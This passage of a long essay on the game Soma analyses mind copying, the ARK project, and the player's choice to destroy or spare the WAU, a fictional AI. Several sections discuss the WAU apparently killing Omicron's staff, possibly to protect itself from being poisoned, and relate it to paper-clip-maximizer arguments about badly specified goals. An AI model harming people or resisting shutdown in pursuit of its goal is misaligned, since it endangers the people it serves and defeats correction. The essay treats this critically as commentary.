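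The coin toss is therefore a fair way to describe the uncertainty someone might have, just after being copied, about which copy they are. Whether it also describes their uncertainty before the copying is debatable. Some of the crew thought it described what the machine does, and died as a result.

### The player as onlooker

Salisbury had a good understanding of all this before the launch. She told herself that it was not a coin toss, because both later Simons were equally continuations of the one in the seat, and that he had reason to be both frightened and excited. She was still badly disappointed when the view returned to the seabed, because she had wanted to be the one who went.

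She argues that this disappointment is the player's. During the countdown she was outside the story, waiting to find out which Simon she would get. In a real fission, nobody would be waiting to find that out. One man would press a button, and afterwards there would be two men, one of whom would be upset. She thinks it would be irrational for Simon-3 to wish that he had been the one who uploaded, because if things had been the other way round, he would be in the same situation.

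This rules out the kind of regret people feel when their lottery ticket is one number off, but Simon-3 still has plenty of others. He can want sunlight and company, as he could if the ARK had never existed, and he can resent Catherine for letting him expect a different outcome.

A writer at Critical Video Game Studies suggests imagining the two endings in the opposite order. The player would wake up on the ARK at once and find out about the man in the suit only after the credits. The events would be the same and the same two Simons would exist, but probably far fewer players would feel that the upload had failed. If so, Salisbury is right that much of the shock comes from the way the game tells the story. The same writer had grown so used to following the copy that staying behind was a harsh surprise, and then found Simon-4 foreign despite his human hands.

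Calixto suggests that players follow the copy so readily because their own experience feels unbroken. A film audience can recognise a cut from one room to another as the director's decision, but a player who blacks out in one chair and wakes up in another has been there the whole time. The player's continuity accounts for much of the sense that one Simon has come all the way from Toronto, but it doesn't show that anything passed from Simon-2 to Simon-3.

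Sawa considers this bond between player and character central to the game. She reads Soma through *posthumanism*, a body of theory that sees people as entangled with machines, animals and one another rather than as self-contained individuals. In her reading, identity emerges from the interaction between Simon and the player as they work out who he is. She contrasts this with *transhumanism*, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, such as by uploading minds. Simon has received what some transhumanists want, and it has left him alienated and confused.

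Simon's misery is weak evidence against uploading, since he has also lost everyone he knew and the surface of the planet. Sawa herself points out that Catherine accepts what she is. The idea that players share Simon's identity also fits the launch badly, because they could see the room as he did without sharing his beliefs about it. Salisbury was afraid of being left behind while Simon still trusted Catherine, and the writer at Critical Video Game Studies felt the dread of the ending while Simon still didn't understand it.

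### Why Simon doesn't see it coming

Simon-3 irritates some players because he has met the man he was copied from, yet still sits down at Phi expecting to travel to the ARK. His surprise can look like a flaw in the writing to anyone who has already worked out what will happen. *SOMA and Personal Identity* argues that he is in denial, as he was about his body, and the Tampere reviewer finds his clinging to hope very human.

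His memories also mislead him. He remembers being copied twice, and both times he sat down in one place and woke up in another, so in his experience copying has always moved him. The last in any chain of copies would remember the same thing, because it doesn't have the memories of those who stayed behind. Seeing Simon-2 in the chair should have corrected this belief, but that was a single observation against two vivid memories of arriving. Catherine could have explained it again, but she needed him to launch the ARK.

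Parfit's experience suggests that even a clear explanation might not have convinced Simon. In *A Response*, Parfit admits that if he were the traveller with the failing heart, he would find his own theory hard to believe. Whenever he forgets the arguments, his old belief in some deeper fact about survival returns. He had been publishing on personal identity for sixteen years by then, while Simon-3 has had two days at most. Players who are well ahead of Simon may still find his conversations with Catherine tiresome, but an intelligent person could make the same mistake.

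## The ARK, the crew's own plan for preserving humanity

The ARK, the satellite that leaves without Simon-3, began as Catherine Chun's hobby. She was working on an artificial reality capsule, a machine that ran a small simulated world, and the name ARK plays on its initials. Its inhabitants were only compressed models of people, made with David Munshi's scanning technology. *Timeline of events in SOMA* describes them as "flat", and nobody would have thought that running one saved a person's life.

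### The Vivarium

The WAU provided the brain-scanning technique that Catherine's capsule lacked. When the corrupted machine drew Imogen Reed into its artificial reality on 6 June 2103, Catherine noted in her log that it looked almost like a trap for scientists and that it imitated her capsule. She called it the Vivarium, after the glass tanks in which people keep small animals. On 14 June she took it apart and found perfect copies of brain scans inside. A week later, she wrote in her journal that she would "save humanity" with a capsule holding everyone on PATHOS-II. She didn't fully understand how the Vivarium made its scans, so she planned just to copy the technique.

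The SOMA Wiki calls the ARK the Vivarium's successor, but the WAU seems to have taken the idea of a simulated world from Catherine. She in turn got from the WAU a way to fill such a world with complete people.

By June 2103 the WAU had already put complete minds into a simulated world, the Vivarium, which is most of what the ARK does. This makes it harder to treat the ARK as the human alternative to the WAU's methods. Nobody knows whether the WAU meant the Vivarium as a home or just as a way to collect scans. If it was a home, the WAU had found the crew's preferred solution before they did, but it also kept putting minds into broken robots.

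### A summer of scanning

The project received official approval on 3 July. Catherine scanned herself the next day and then scanned at most one colleague a day. Robin Bass told her the work was really important, while the software engineer Ian Pedersen conceded that it would be "something to do". According to "The Coin Flip" in *SOMA Short Stories*, the staff answered surveys about how they felt and what form the project should take, and the project became Theta's last official effort. The story compares the ARK, as a reminder that humanity had existed, to the golden record that the Voyager probe carried into space in 1977.

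The crew wanted the ARK to keep somebody living as well as to serve as a reminder of humanity. An archive of dormant scans would have been enough for a reminder, and nobody could have suffered in it. Catherine started running the scans long before the launch. When Peter Strasky comes for his, she tells him that the simulated world is easier to improve now that it has "product testers". She reads their data but tries not to talk to them directly. The people she scanned had agreed to send copies of themselves to paradise, but there is no sign that they had agreed to let those copies test it while it was unfinished.

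Mark Sarang, Carthage's representative at Theta, had the seventh scan on 12 July and took his own life immediately afterwards. The security chief, John Strohmeier, forced his way into Sarang's room, against company rules, to find out why. The project stopped for seventeen days. By 2 September, Catherine had scanned thirty people at Theta, including herself, and seven of them had died by suicide. Strohmeier had warned her in late August that one more death would end the project. She tried to conceal the next death with Strasky's help, and the scanning stopped with seven people still waiting.

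The timeline doesn't give a motive for each death, and some of the seven may never have believed Sarang's theory. But in "The Coin Flip", Catherine tells Bass that people used to laugh off the scan because they knew they couldn't get inside the ARK. She says that after Sarang, everyone hoped to be the one who got in and was disappointed.

Catherine didn't teach this doctrine, and she asked Strasky not to act on it. But she knew what the people she scanned were hoping for, and she only told them not to get their hopes up. When Bass asked how she could stand it, she replied, "Because it's important." If she had stopped for good after the fourth death, in mid-August, the ARK would have had twelve fewer passengers, and three more of her colleagues might have survived the summer.

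### Sarang's argument

Sarang told Catherine that people could "go on living through the reality of continuity". His reasoning, as "The Coin Flip" reports it, has four steps:

1. At the moment of scanning, the copy and the person scanned are exactly the same self.
2. They become two individuals only later, as their experiences diverge.
3. If the original dies at once, that self has only one path left, which is the one on the ARK.
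4. The person therefore wakes up there.

Calixto writes that Sarang offered people a fifty-fifty chance of reaching the ARK. In the story, though, Sarang's followers believe they can avoid those odds because nobody will remain at Theta to miss out.

Sarang's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "same". Two prints of a photograph can be exactly alike and still be two prints, and destroying one doesn't affect the other. If Sarang means only that the two selves are exactly alike, then a single self doesn't have to continue in whichever one survives. If he means that they are literally one self, he has assumed what he set out to prove. The death would also be pointless, because that self would already be on the ARK.

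His timing doesn't work either. By his own second step, the person and the copy begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differ. Everyone who sat in Catherine's chair felt the helmet lift and saw that they were still at Theta, experiences the copy never had.

Robert Nozick proposed a theory that would help Sarang more. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he argued roughly that a person continues as whichever later being is their closest continuer. On this theory, the original's death might make the copy count as the same person, because the copy would no longer have a rival. But the death would change only what the copy counts as. The copy's life on the ARK would go exactly as it would have anyway, and the person in the chair would lose the rest of their life.

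A thread on Frictional's forum, *The coin toss revisited*, sets out two opposing views of Sarang's decision. One is that he is foolish to see a way out and is simply killing himself. The other is that he has nothing to lose, because one brain goes in and an identical one survives. The second view might suit a teleporter that destroys travellers as it copies them, but Catherine's scanner leaves people unharmed, so two people carry on unless the original dies.

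Several sceptics came to accept Sarang's view after his death, although his death gave them no evidence for it. Strasky went back to work after his scan, and his copy would have remembered arriving just as smoothly as Sarang's copy did. In a comment on Young's *SOMA EP8* (2016), a reader called Alex pointed out that the death hides the evidence of copying but doesn't change the fact that copying took place.

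### The quarrel over the launch

At Christmas, Catherine and four colleagues took the finished ARK down into the abyss. They scanned nearly everyone they met at Omicron and Tau, including Johan Ross, the man who most wanted to destroy the WAU. Ross found the idea "silly, but endearing", and the ARK may carry a copy of him.

At Phi, most of the team became afraid to launch the ARK. Pedersen feared that the dusty atmosphere and a damaged gun barrel would wreck it, and wanted to keep it on the seabed. Catherine insisted on launching. A scuffle followed, and he struck her on the head and killed her. He called it an accident, and the manual for their diving suits does warn that the suits make people stronger. The others took the ARK back to Tau, where it stayed until Simon came for it in May. Before he died, Pedersen told the others he had been wrong.

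His worry had been reasonable, but the ARK's power supply was a reason to launch. According to the wiki, its batteries could last a couple of decades, while solar power in orbit could in theory run it for thousands of years. If those figures mean 20 and 2,000 years, a launch with more than a one per cent chance of success gives the passengers a longer expected life than staying on the seabed on batteries. They might have done better there with power from the station, but then they would have depended on the WAU.

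If the launch had failed, though, everyone aboard would have lost their twenty years at once, which an average doesn't show. The passengers had the most at stake, and Catherine already had some of them running, but nobody seems to have considered asking them.

### Questioning Brandon Wan

Simon and Catherine treat a stored mind even more casually at Theta. They need a security code to reach the submarine, and Brandon Wan, who worked with Strohmeier, knew it. He is dead, but the laboratory still has his scan from August.

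Simon and Catherine load Wan's scan into the ARK's test software and choose a setting for him, such as a beach or a ski lodge. Wan expected to wake in the scanning chair, so he panics when he finds himself alone in a strange place with a voice asking for a password. They stop the simulation, change something and start him again. Simon searches Wan's room and finds a recording of Wan's friend Alice, so that Catherine can impersonate her. He also fetches a simulated copy of the scan room. According to The Escapist's *Keep Continuity in SOMA to Finish the Theta Cipher Puzzle*, this room and the false Alice are the combination that works. Wan thinks his scan has just ended, chats with his friend and gives her the password.

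Young felt that Wan should have coped better because he had grown up around this technology. One of Young's readers suggested that Wan suspected the WAU of breaking into his mind to gain access to the station. If so, someone was breaking in, but it was not the WAU.

Wan also has little chance of withholding the code. Simon and Catherine learn something from each attempt, while he starts every conversation from the same moment in August and, unlike a living prisoner, can't remember what he has already been asked. Even if each run had only a one in ten chance of success, independently of the others, twenty runs would give them an 88 per cent chance of getting the code.

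Wan had agreed to be scanned so that a copy of him could live on the ARK. Salisbury thinks people like him didn't know what they were getting into. She advises her readers against being scanned, except perhaps the last human alive, because nobody can know what others will do with the data. Calixto notes that engineers also use "continuity" to mean keeping a business running after a disruption, and describes the upload as a kind of asset protection, which makes Wan one of the assets in this scene.

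Simon and Catherine have a good reason to want the code, since the ARK will never leave without them. Wan also had a good reason to help, since a copy of him is presumably on board. Neither The Escapist nor Gamepressure's *Theta station* mentions an option to tell him the truth. It might have failed, but they could have tried it as easily as the beach scenario.

Just before the simulation ends, Catherine stops pretending and apologises. Daemian Lucifer, one of Young's readers, found this cruel because it told a man about to be switched off that none of what he had experienced was real. Another reader, Felblood, guessed that apologising made Catherine feel better and that she saw the shutdown as resetting the man's memory. The player can then delete the laboratory's stored scans, which at least prevents anyone from doing this to them again.

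The WAU also took scans without permission, but as far as anyone can tell, it ran them to keep the people alive. Simon and Catherine run Wan's scan to get a password and stop him once they have it.

### Life in a simulated world

Nozick's experience machine, which one of Young's readers compared to the dreams at Theta, is also a test for the ARK. Nozick introduced it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people want to do things and also to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or anything else. He also objected that the machine would confine people to a world no deeper than humans can make.

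The ARK does better than the tank on the first two points. Its residents know where they are, and the people they meet are other conscious minds, so they can make real friends, keep promises or treat each other badly. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are genuine realities in which people can live meaningful lives. Nozick's last objection still applies, because the residents can't reach anything outside the ARK's forest, park and city. Salisbury finds such a closed existence bleak, though she asks what else the crew could have done.

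Some of the resistance to the machine may come from attachment to the life people already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told people they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. About half preferred to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, and a large majority did when he told them they were really in prison. Life on PATHOS-II is closer to the prison case. The copies on the ARK have no bodies to go back to, so their only alternative to the simulation is to stop existing.

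The crew prepared a Calibration Survey to ask people on the ARK about their new existence. The player can fill it in on the station and again on arrival. Its eight multiple-choice questions cover the body, mind and senses, and whether the new existence feels like a continuation of the old one or has nothing to do with it. The seventh question is whether it will be a life worth living. The last is "Would you rather be removed from the project and accept death?", with the possible answers no, maybe and yes.

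Taking the survey twice lets the player compare the body the WAU built with the one the ARK simulates. Salisbury was excited when she arrived and answered quite positively, saying that her senses were good and that she felt more connected to her new self. But anyone would be cheerful just after leaving the seabed for sunshine, so answers given a year later would be more informative, and answers given a century later even more so. Frictional never tallied the players' responses.

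The survey is also central to Pina Arrabal's *Discurso videolúdico y transhumanismo en SOMA* (2021), which examines how the game presents mind uploading through its places, objects, enemies, dialogue and moral choices as well as its text. He argues that Soma depicts fission, not continuity, and compares copying to having a child. In both cases, a new being begins with much already settled, then goes its own way, and the parent need not die. He cites the scholar Rafael de Moura, who regards Sarang as a sectarian making a false promise of immortality.

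The comparison with parenthood explains why the ARK can't rescue anyone who sits for a scan, since people don't escape death by having children. It fits less well on consent, because the copies remember agreeing to the scan, while no child has agreed to be born.

Pina Arrabal suggests that the hidden question in the repeated survey is whether players still think the same about uploading as when they started. He concludes that the game isn't clearly for or against uploading, because the story raises many dangers but ends with Simon in an apparent Eden. That seems right about the ending, but the Wan scene is less neutral because it shows what can happen to a scan that never leaves the laboratory.

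### The ARK and the WAU compared

| | The ARK | The WAU's work |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Given for the scan, but not for tests or questioning | Apparently never sought |
| Awareness of one's condition | Residents know that they are copies in a simulation | Most copies think they are human, though Simon learns otherwise |
| Quality of life | Pleasant on arrival, unknown later | From Semken's agony to the possible happy dreams at Theta |
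| Freedom to leave | No known exit | None for Amy or the sleepers, though Simon can walk away |
| Duration | Thousands of years in theory | Unknown, and dependent on the station |
| Number saved | Thirty scans from Theta, others from Omicron and Tau, and Simon | At most a dozen sleepers, a few other bodies and an unknown number of copies |

Comparing the ARK and the WAU by numbers doesn't settle much, because counting scans favours whichever makes the most copies. Neither plan did much for the crew who were alive in 2103. The ARK was never going to save them, and fear of the WAU's creatures helped to trap the crew at Tau.

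The essayist at AmbiGaming Corner sees both projects as well intentioned and as partly failing even as they succeed. A sceptic could add that both use the same scanning technique to make copies, call this saving people, and offer no way out; the ARK just has nicer surroundings. TV Tropes calls the ARK a "Gilded Cage" in which a few personalities live until the satellite fails, with no children except wholly artificial ones, and raises the possibility that the WAU was the better option for perpetuating humanity. Unlike the drifting ARK, the WAU can still change the world outside itself.

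The ARK's residents may still depend on a caretaker. Catherine mentions that she will have to align the solar panels once the ARK is in orbit. Echo Tango, another of Young's readers, inferred from this that she has administrator access to everything. If so, a few dozen people depend on one engineer for power and weather, as the crew once depended on the WAU for air.

The ARK also differs from the WAU's plan in consent and honesty. If the WAU had put everyone into a Vivarium as pleasant as the ARK without asking, and let them believe that they had never left home, most people would still feel that it had wronged them. The people who joined the ARK discussed it first, helped to shape it and could refuse, and their copies know what happened. On consent and honesty, the ARK is the better answer, though Catherine kept to both only as far as the scan itself.

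The ARK's most serious omission is a way for residents to leave. In *SOMA EP17* (2016), Young worries about residents who have had enough after a few thousand years, and asks whether they can stop taking part or die. He would probably decline an invitation unless it came with tools for composing music and building his own worlds. Deleting anyone who answers yes to the survey's last question would be a crude solution, because even a decade of unhappiness might pass. A scan can stop and start again without noticing the gap, as Catherine does between terminals, so the ARK could pause a tired resident for a century and then repeat the question.

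## The choice to destroy the WAU or spare it

### What happens at Alpha

Simon-3 can destroy the WAU at Site Alpha, which he passes through after finding the ARK at Tau and before launching it from Phi. Johan Ross has been trying to reach him for some time. If the player radios Omicron from Upsilon early in the game, a voice tells Simon to kill himself, and TV Tropes reports that the subtitles identify the speaker as Ross. At Alpha, Ross guides Simon to the core laboratory, where the WAU has grown into something like a giant heart, and begs him to poison it.

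Simon has been carrying the poison without knowing it. At Omicron he used structure gel to repair the power suit that became his second body, and that gel came from a batch altered to kill the WAU. Fandom credits the batch to Raleigh Herber, Omicron's dispatcher, while *Timeline of events in SOMA* attributes it to the staff, acting on Ross's instructions. Neither explains how the poison works. Since the gel carries instructions and the WAU is linked to all of it, the altered strain presumably spreads instructions that the WAU can't survive. The headless body inside the suit is Herber's. She died in January when she was about to take the poison to Alpha, and Simon brings her body there in May.

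To poison the WAU, the player pushes Simon's arm into the heart, and Simon may lose the hand. To refuse, the player walks round the heart to a door behind it. According to Fandom's walkthrough, Simon blacks out either way and wakes up beside the heart, where a player who refused can still change their mind. Ross tries to force Simon to poison the WAU if he refuses. Once Simon has done it, Ross tries to kill him, because Simon's body tolerates the poison and the WAU might learn from it how to tolerate the poison too. In both cases, a sea monster kills Ross and then chases Simon towards Phi.

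After that, the choice hardly comes up again. Either way, the ARK launches and Simon-3 stays behind. The WAU's creatures remain active even after the poisoning, which MechaCrash, one of Shamus's readers, attributed to a slow poison. In *So what was the point of Johan Ross, site Alpha*, Eourist (2024) had expected the ending to depend on the decision and wondered what they had missed. A player called Slithersy replied that everything the WAU controls, including Simon, would eventually die without it, and that if it survived it might one day rebuild a society of people like him, though Slithersy admitted that the rebuilding was fan speculation. In a Steam thread started by himmatsj (2015), a player named Larry called the game's moral decisions shallow because they have no consequences.

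The studio meant to leave the judgement open. In Frictional Games' *Q&A with Frictional writer Ian Thomas*, Thomas says that a game should raise a moral question without answering it, because a fixed message puts off part of the audience and a grey area may change people's minds. That is a good reason not to punish or reward the player, but a weaker one for leaving out what is at stake. Eourist sided with Ross at once, and the idea that the WAU might have a future worth considering came up only in the replies, nine years after the game's release.

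### The deaths at Omicron

Ross blames the WAU for killing everyone at Omicron. From the last days of December 2103, while the WAU was repairing his corpse there, its electromagnetic fields gave the staff headaches and nosebleeds. Even Peter Strasky, at Theta, called Herber for painkillers because he felt as if his head was about to explode.

Meanwhile, Ross was sending messages into Herber's mind, by means the game doesn't explain, and she learned from him about Alpha and the poison. On 16 January she told Strasky that she had something important to do and would be away for a couple of days, then got into her power suit. Julia Dahl was recording a log about Herber's plan when her black box overloaded and her head burst. The rest of the staff died the same way, including Herber, who was still sitting in her suit.

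Their deaths also doomed the people who escaped from Theta that day. Strasky and three others crossed the seabed to Omicron, but it was under quarantine and nobody answered. They left Vigdis Jonsdottir, who was unresponsive, by the door with her suit in stasis. The others turned back and ran short of oxygen. Strasky took off his helmet rather than wait to suffocate.

Ross tells Simon that Herber was going to deal with the WAU, "but the WAU shrieked". The timing supports his account, since the interference had gone on for almost three weeks without killing anyone and became fatal just as Herber was about to leave. But around the same time, Lisa Cameron expected the repair to finish within hours, so a final surge of energy into Ross's body would explain the timing equally well. Ross is also a poor witness to the WAU's motive, because he was lying in a containment cell and already wanted the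 WAU dead. The shriek he describes could have been an attack, an alarm or just noise.

Self-defence doesn't easily explain the number of deaths either. The WAU needed to stop one woman, but it killed a whole station of people it was supposedly trying to keep alive. When Simon stands in front of the heart with the same poison four months later, it does nothing to stop him. Shamus's readers disagreed about why. Felblood thought that the WAU had no drive to preserve itself. Sarachim replied that it had shown one at Omicron but had no means of fighting Simon, and Daemian Lucifer asked whether it even knew that he was poisonous. Steve Online suggested a third motive for the killings, that the WAU wanted Ross back and the staff were keeping him locked up.

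The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and the WAU doesn't look safe under any of them. If it killed to protect itself or to get Ross back, anyone who stands in its way is in danger. If the deaths were an accident, it killed a station full of people while restoring one dead man, after they had bled from the eyes for weeks.

### The case for destroying it

Ross argues in his logs that nobody can trust a machine to understand what it means to be human. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because in the same log he asks where the line lies and doesn't answer. Felblood turned the argument against Ross, describing him as prepared to exterminate humanity rather than let it become something outside his own narrow definition. Ross has seen more of the WAU's results than anyone, but he does judge for others which lives are worth continuing, and he proposes to end the lives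 the WAU sustains without asking the people living them.

At Alpha, Ross makes a more urgent claim, that humanity will suffer forever if the WAU survives. This puzzled Shamus, who had just watched the last human die and had seen no sign that the WAU had touched the ARK. Sarachim explained that Ross meant the half-living bodies, the scans in robots and all those the WAU had yet to make, none of whom had agreed to take part. Narkis compared their prospects to "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", Harlan Ellison's story about a computer that keeps the last few humans alive to torment them. Ellison's computer hates its prisoners and the WAU apparently doesn't, but Carl Semken suffers anyway. The evidence doesn't support "forever", because nobody knows how long the station's power or its walls will last.

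Peter H. Coffin questioned the point about consent, arguing that you can't ask a stored scan anything without running it, and that the robots Simon meets want help or relief, not death. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes the robots would thank Simon for killing them. But some of them don't know what they are, and asking for relief doesn't show that they want the life the WAU gives them.

The same difficulty arises with Amy Azzaro. According to TV Tropes, she is in great distress after Simon pulls the first cable but says she doesn't want to die. If that is right, someone who poisons the WAU for her sake is acting against her wishes. Sarah Lindwall is the person in the game who clearly asks to die, but an ordinary machine is keeping her alive, not the WAU. Mercy toward the people the WAU has already made is therefore a weaker reason for killing it than it first appears, though sparing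 future people from the same condition may still be a strong one.

Daemian Lucifer destroyed the WAU because it was polluting marine life, which might otherwise recover and in time repopulate the surface. Felblood answered that the station's counts of whales and squid had dropped to zero at the impact and risen rapidly once the WAU began to spread, so the ocean was already full of "zombie whales". Daemian Lucifer said he would still prefer living plankton. If Felblood is right about the whales, there is less natural life to save than Daemian Lucifer hoped, and poisoning the WAU might kill much of what now swims there. If Felblood is wrong, protecting marine life is one of the best reasons to kill the WAU, because it doesn't depend on what counts as human.

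Decius thought everyone was worrying about the wrong thing. He considered the WAU the only hope for intelligent life, since copies on a satellite can't affect the world. But he would still have killed it, because he thought its goal was so badly specified that more progress would take it further from anything he might want.

### The case for sparing it

The best-known defence is a 19-point list that 1minus1is0 posted on Frictional's forum three days after the game came out. He argues that the WAU is benevolent, that it was getting better at making people, and that Simon-2 is the first of a "New Humanity". He says this new humanity is hardier than the old one and could repopulate the Earth and even the solar system. He calls Ross, who wants to stop this, "a dick". The post mixes careful reading of the logs with a lot of invention, so the table separates the two.

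| Claim in the post | Support in the game's documents |
|---|---|
| The WAU is trying to save people | Good: Ross, its enemy, writes the same |
| It secretly scanned people in the pilot seats | Good: Catherine Chun reached this conclusion in June 2103 |
| It could scan anybody at a distance, at almost any time | Weak: the known scans involved a seat or the Vivarium |
| It failed repeatedly before it made Simon-2 | Partial: the robots are failures of a sort, but the logs of the seat show only one earlier attempt |
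| It built Simon-2 from Simon's scan and Imogen Reed's together | Weak: the log names only Simon's scan, and Reed supplied the body |
| It keeps backups, so destroying a robot doesn't lose the person | Plausible but unrecorded |
| It would have made a robot body for everyone on PATHOS-II | None |
| It let the crew build the ARK out of respect for their free will | None |
| It had no choice but to kill the staff at Omicron | Disputed: he later allowed that it might have been an accident |

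The case for sparing the WAU depends on what it would have achieved. There is almost no evidence about that, though there is good evidence of what it was trying to do and how it got its material.

The replies on the forum were mixed. A player called humanoid found the post interesting but asked why the WAU, if it was linked to Catherine and Simon, didn't use them for its own purposes. 1minus1is0 answered that a connection to the WAU is not mind control. According to Fandom, it also doesn't appear to control Simon, Catherine or Ross, which counts in its favour, since all three are free to work against it. RossisBoss thought that nobody could sympathise with the WAU and that it would keep making more Simons from its library of scans. 1minus1is0 expected this too and was looking forward to it. Kein had poisoned the WAU to protect the launch, then realised that it was never going to interfere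 and that he might as well have left it to fill the Earth with weird robots.

The WAU's lack of malice matters less than its defenders suppose, because the player is deciding whether to let it continue, not whether it deserves blame. Daemian Lucifer pointed out that cancer also doesn't let anything die.

A better argument for sparing the WAU, which doesn't rely on 1minus1is0's inventions, is that it doesn't mean giving up the ARK, which will leave whatever happens at Alpha. A reader commenting on Kotaku's article proposed launching the ARK and leaving the WAU to fix its flaws. In Eourist's thread, a player called Firethorn gave this as his reason for sparing it. He doubted that the satellite would last more than a couple of centuries and thought the WAU was more likely to leave a lasting legacy. With Sarah dead, the WAU may also be the only thing on Earth still making minds, and once it is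 gone, nobody left on the seabed knows how to make another. Thomas Grip told Kotaku that he had never taken the WAU's side and hadn't written the game with that in mind, but he called the argument "pretty good".

Sparing the WAU would not harm the people on the ARK, but Amy, the sleepers at Theta and any minds it starts up in future would suffer from its experiments.

### How play shapes the verdict

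The players Shamus and Echo Tango both killed the WAU because it was making the monsters that had harassed them throughout the game. The monsters had killed Echo Tango so often that he never had time to think about the philosophy, and he hadn't understood that the WAU was trying to save anybody.

The WAU also keeps Simon going. He heals by putting his hand into one of its growths, though usually one of its creatures has injured him. Gamepressure's *Alpha station* tells players to put a hand into the heart just as they have done dozens of times before, but this time the movement kills the WAU. Growths on the way to Phi and inside the station offer healing afterwards, and neither Fandom's walkthrough nor Gamepressure's *Phi station* limits it to players who spared the WAU. The game rewards players who refuse this help. According to TV Tropes' *Trivia / SOMA*, one of the four fragments of a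 hidden password appears only if the player finishes without healing at the growths.

The creatures seem different when they pose no danger. About two months after Soma's release, Daniel Childers published a free modification called Wuss Mode because his friends and family kept quitting at the first monster. He made the creatures harmless instead of deleting them, which was easier to program and kept more of the atmosphere. The modification had roughly 15,000 subscribers by the time The Ringer (2017) interviewed him. Childers thought it worked because Soma leaves the creatures' intentions open, whereas a film-style alien that stopped attacking would make no sense.

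Andy Kelly tried the mod for PC Gamer's *Taming SOMA's monsters with the Wuss Mode mod* and found the creatures "strangely pathetic", as lost and confused as he was. He also noticed story details that he had been too stressed to take in before. In *Soma: meanderings by a wuss*, Andrew Plotkin (2016) called the creatures pitiable, wretched things but still found them threatening. He wrote that it is hard to sit down at a computer with a howling monster behind you.

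The official Safe Mode followed on 1 December 2017. Frictional Games' *What is SOMA's Safe Mode?* explains that the studio redesigned the creatures' behaviour by asking what each one should do given its looks, sound and voice. Grip told Motherboard that they now run away when Simon comes close. They can still knock him about if he provokes them. In PC Gamer's *Frictional on designing SOMA's new monster-free Safe Mode*, he describes having to think of them as "inhabitants of the environment" and wonders whether the game should have originally been released that way.

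He also concedes there that meeting the creatures adds little to the game's themes. Before the release, PlayStation Blog's *5 ways the creatures in PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA will scare you* (2015) had promised that each creature would embody part of those themes and make players think about its place in the world. Both may be true, since a creature can have a carefully planned meaning that players don't think about while it is chasing them. Not every critic thought Safe Mode was an improvement. The reviewer for The Tufts Daily (2018) found that it removed much of the atmosphere unless players pretended to be in danger, but preferred it wherever a monster would have kept them from exploring.

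Frictional changed the creatures' behaviour in Safe Mode for players who disliked being hunted, so the mode isn't evidence about the WAU's intentions. It removes Shamus's grievance but not the crew's, since the divers at Delta and the people at Theta die in both versions. A player with time to read the logs will learn more about those deaths and about what the WAU was trying to do.

Nobody seems to have counted how many players kill the WAU. Steam publishes the share of players who earn each achievement, but Game Developer notes that the game has none for its moral choices. Grip spoke of "tons of people" siding with the WAU. Shamus asked readers of his post what they chose and why. In the comments, Daemian Lucifer, Narkis, Echo Tango and Quent said they killed it, and Felblood was its main defender. People who comment on a blog are not a representative sample of a million buyers, and nobody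 has compared the choices of people who played with and without Safe Mode.

### What Simon would need to know

The WAU might learn better methods without learning to want different things. It got better results with Simon than with Semken, though one success is thin evidence of a method. Regj708, another player in Eourist's thread, reports human faces and limbs growing on the fish in the abyss and takes them as a sign that the WAU is working towards flesh-and-blood people. They could equally be a sign that it has no idea what a person is. Felblood, its warmest defender among Shamus's readers, believed that its goals can never change and that it only gets better at pursuing them. If so, better methods would help only if its goals are already close to what people want. A change in how it treats the people it already has, such as waking a sleeper or asking Amy a question, would be the evidence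 to look for.

Correcting the WAU looks difficult but perhaps not impossible. The crew had switched off their outside controls. The needles at Alpha may be useless too, because they suited a small sphere that has since grown across the room. Ross is the one person who might know whether the poison could be a repair instead, but Simon never gets to ask him. Firethorn hoped that the people on the ARK might someday fix the WAU by radio. If the WAU killed Omicron's staff in self-defence, trying to fix it would be dangerous for anyone still on the station.

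The poison would probably kill the sleepers, and Amy too if Simon left her connected. Slithersy thinks it would probably kill Simon as well. It would also end any chance of the WAU restoring somebody. Suppose that, leaving those deaths aside, killing the WAU has a value of zero, and that sparing it leads either to a restored humanity or to lasting misery. If the misery would be as bad as the restoration would be good, sparing the WAU makes sense if restoration is more likely than misery. Someone who thinks the misery would be nine times as bad would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of restoration, and nothing on the station justifies that much confidence.

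That calculation treats the decision as final, but it is final only if Simon uses the poison. If he spares the WAU, he will still be at Phi after the launch, with the poison in his suit and Alpha within reach, as long as he can get past the sea monster again. He could wait a year, see whether the sleepers or Amy were any better off, and then decide, though they would have to endure that year. Simon doesn't consider this because he expects to leave on the ARK. Kein remarked that the decision would make more sense if you were about to stay, then remembered that at least one Simon does stay.

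## How well the story matches alignment research

Players who would give the WAU more time expect a machine with a badly specified goal to produce a good outcome if it keeps working. Alignment researchers had been arguing against that expectation for years when Soma came out, and Frictional had come across at least one of their arguments.

### What the makers had in mind

In a September 2015 PlayStation Blog post, under the heading "The dangers of controlling AI", Frictional writes that people usually imagine something like HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but that the trouble can start with a much simpler machine. The post gives the example of a self-driving car, then describes "a famous experiment" about an AI that values nothing more than paper clips and turns the whole planet into them. Frictional promises that Soma will explore this angle too.

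The studio doesn't name its source. Kotaku credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, and its popularity to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Kotaku's reporter also writes that the experiment partly inspired the WAU. Grip doesn't mention paper clips in the remarks Kotaku quotes, but the studio's post makes the claim easy to believe.

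The WAU is an unusual kind of paper clip maximizer, though, because its goal is to preserve people. In the version Bostrom gave to Salon in 2014, humans are an obstacle because they might switch the AI off, and a resource because their bodies contain useful atoms. The WAU has no reason to want fewer people, and the horror comes from how little something needs for the WAU to count it as a person.

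The reading Grip has described was mostly about minds. He told Mullen (2015), in *SOMA and the evolution of survival horror in videogames*, that the biggest influences were the novelists China Miéville, Greg Egan, Peter Watts and Philip K. Dick. He also named the philosophers Daniel Dennett, David Chalmers, Thomas Metzinger and John Searle, and said he had been interested in consciousness for almost twenty years. Before the release, he gave PC Gamer a shorter list of novelists, with "a bunch of Lovecraft sprinkled on top".

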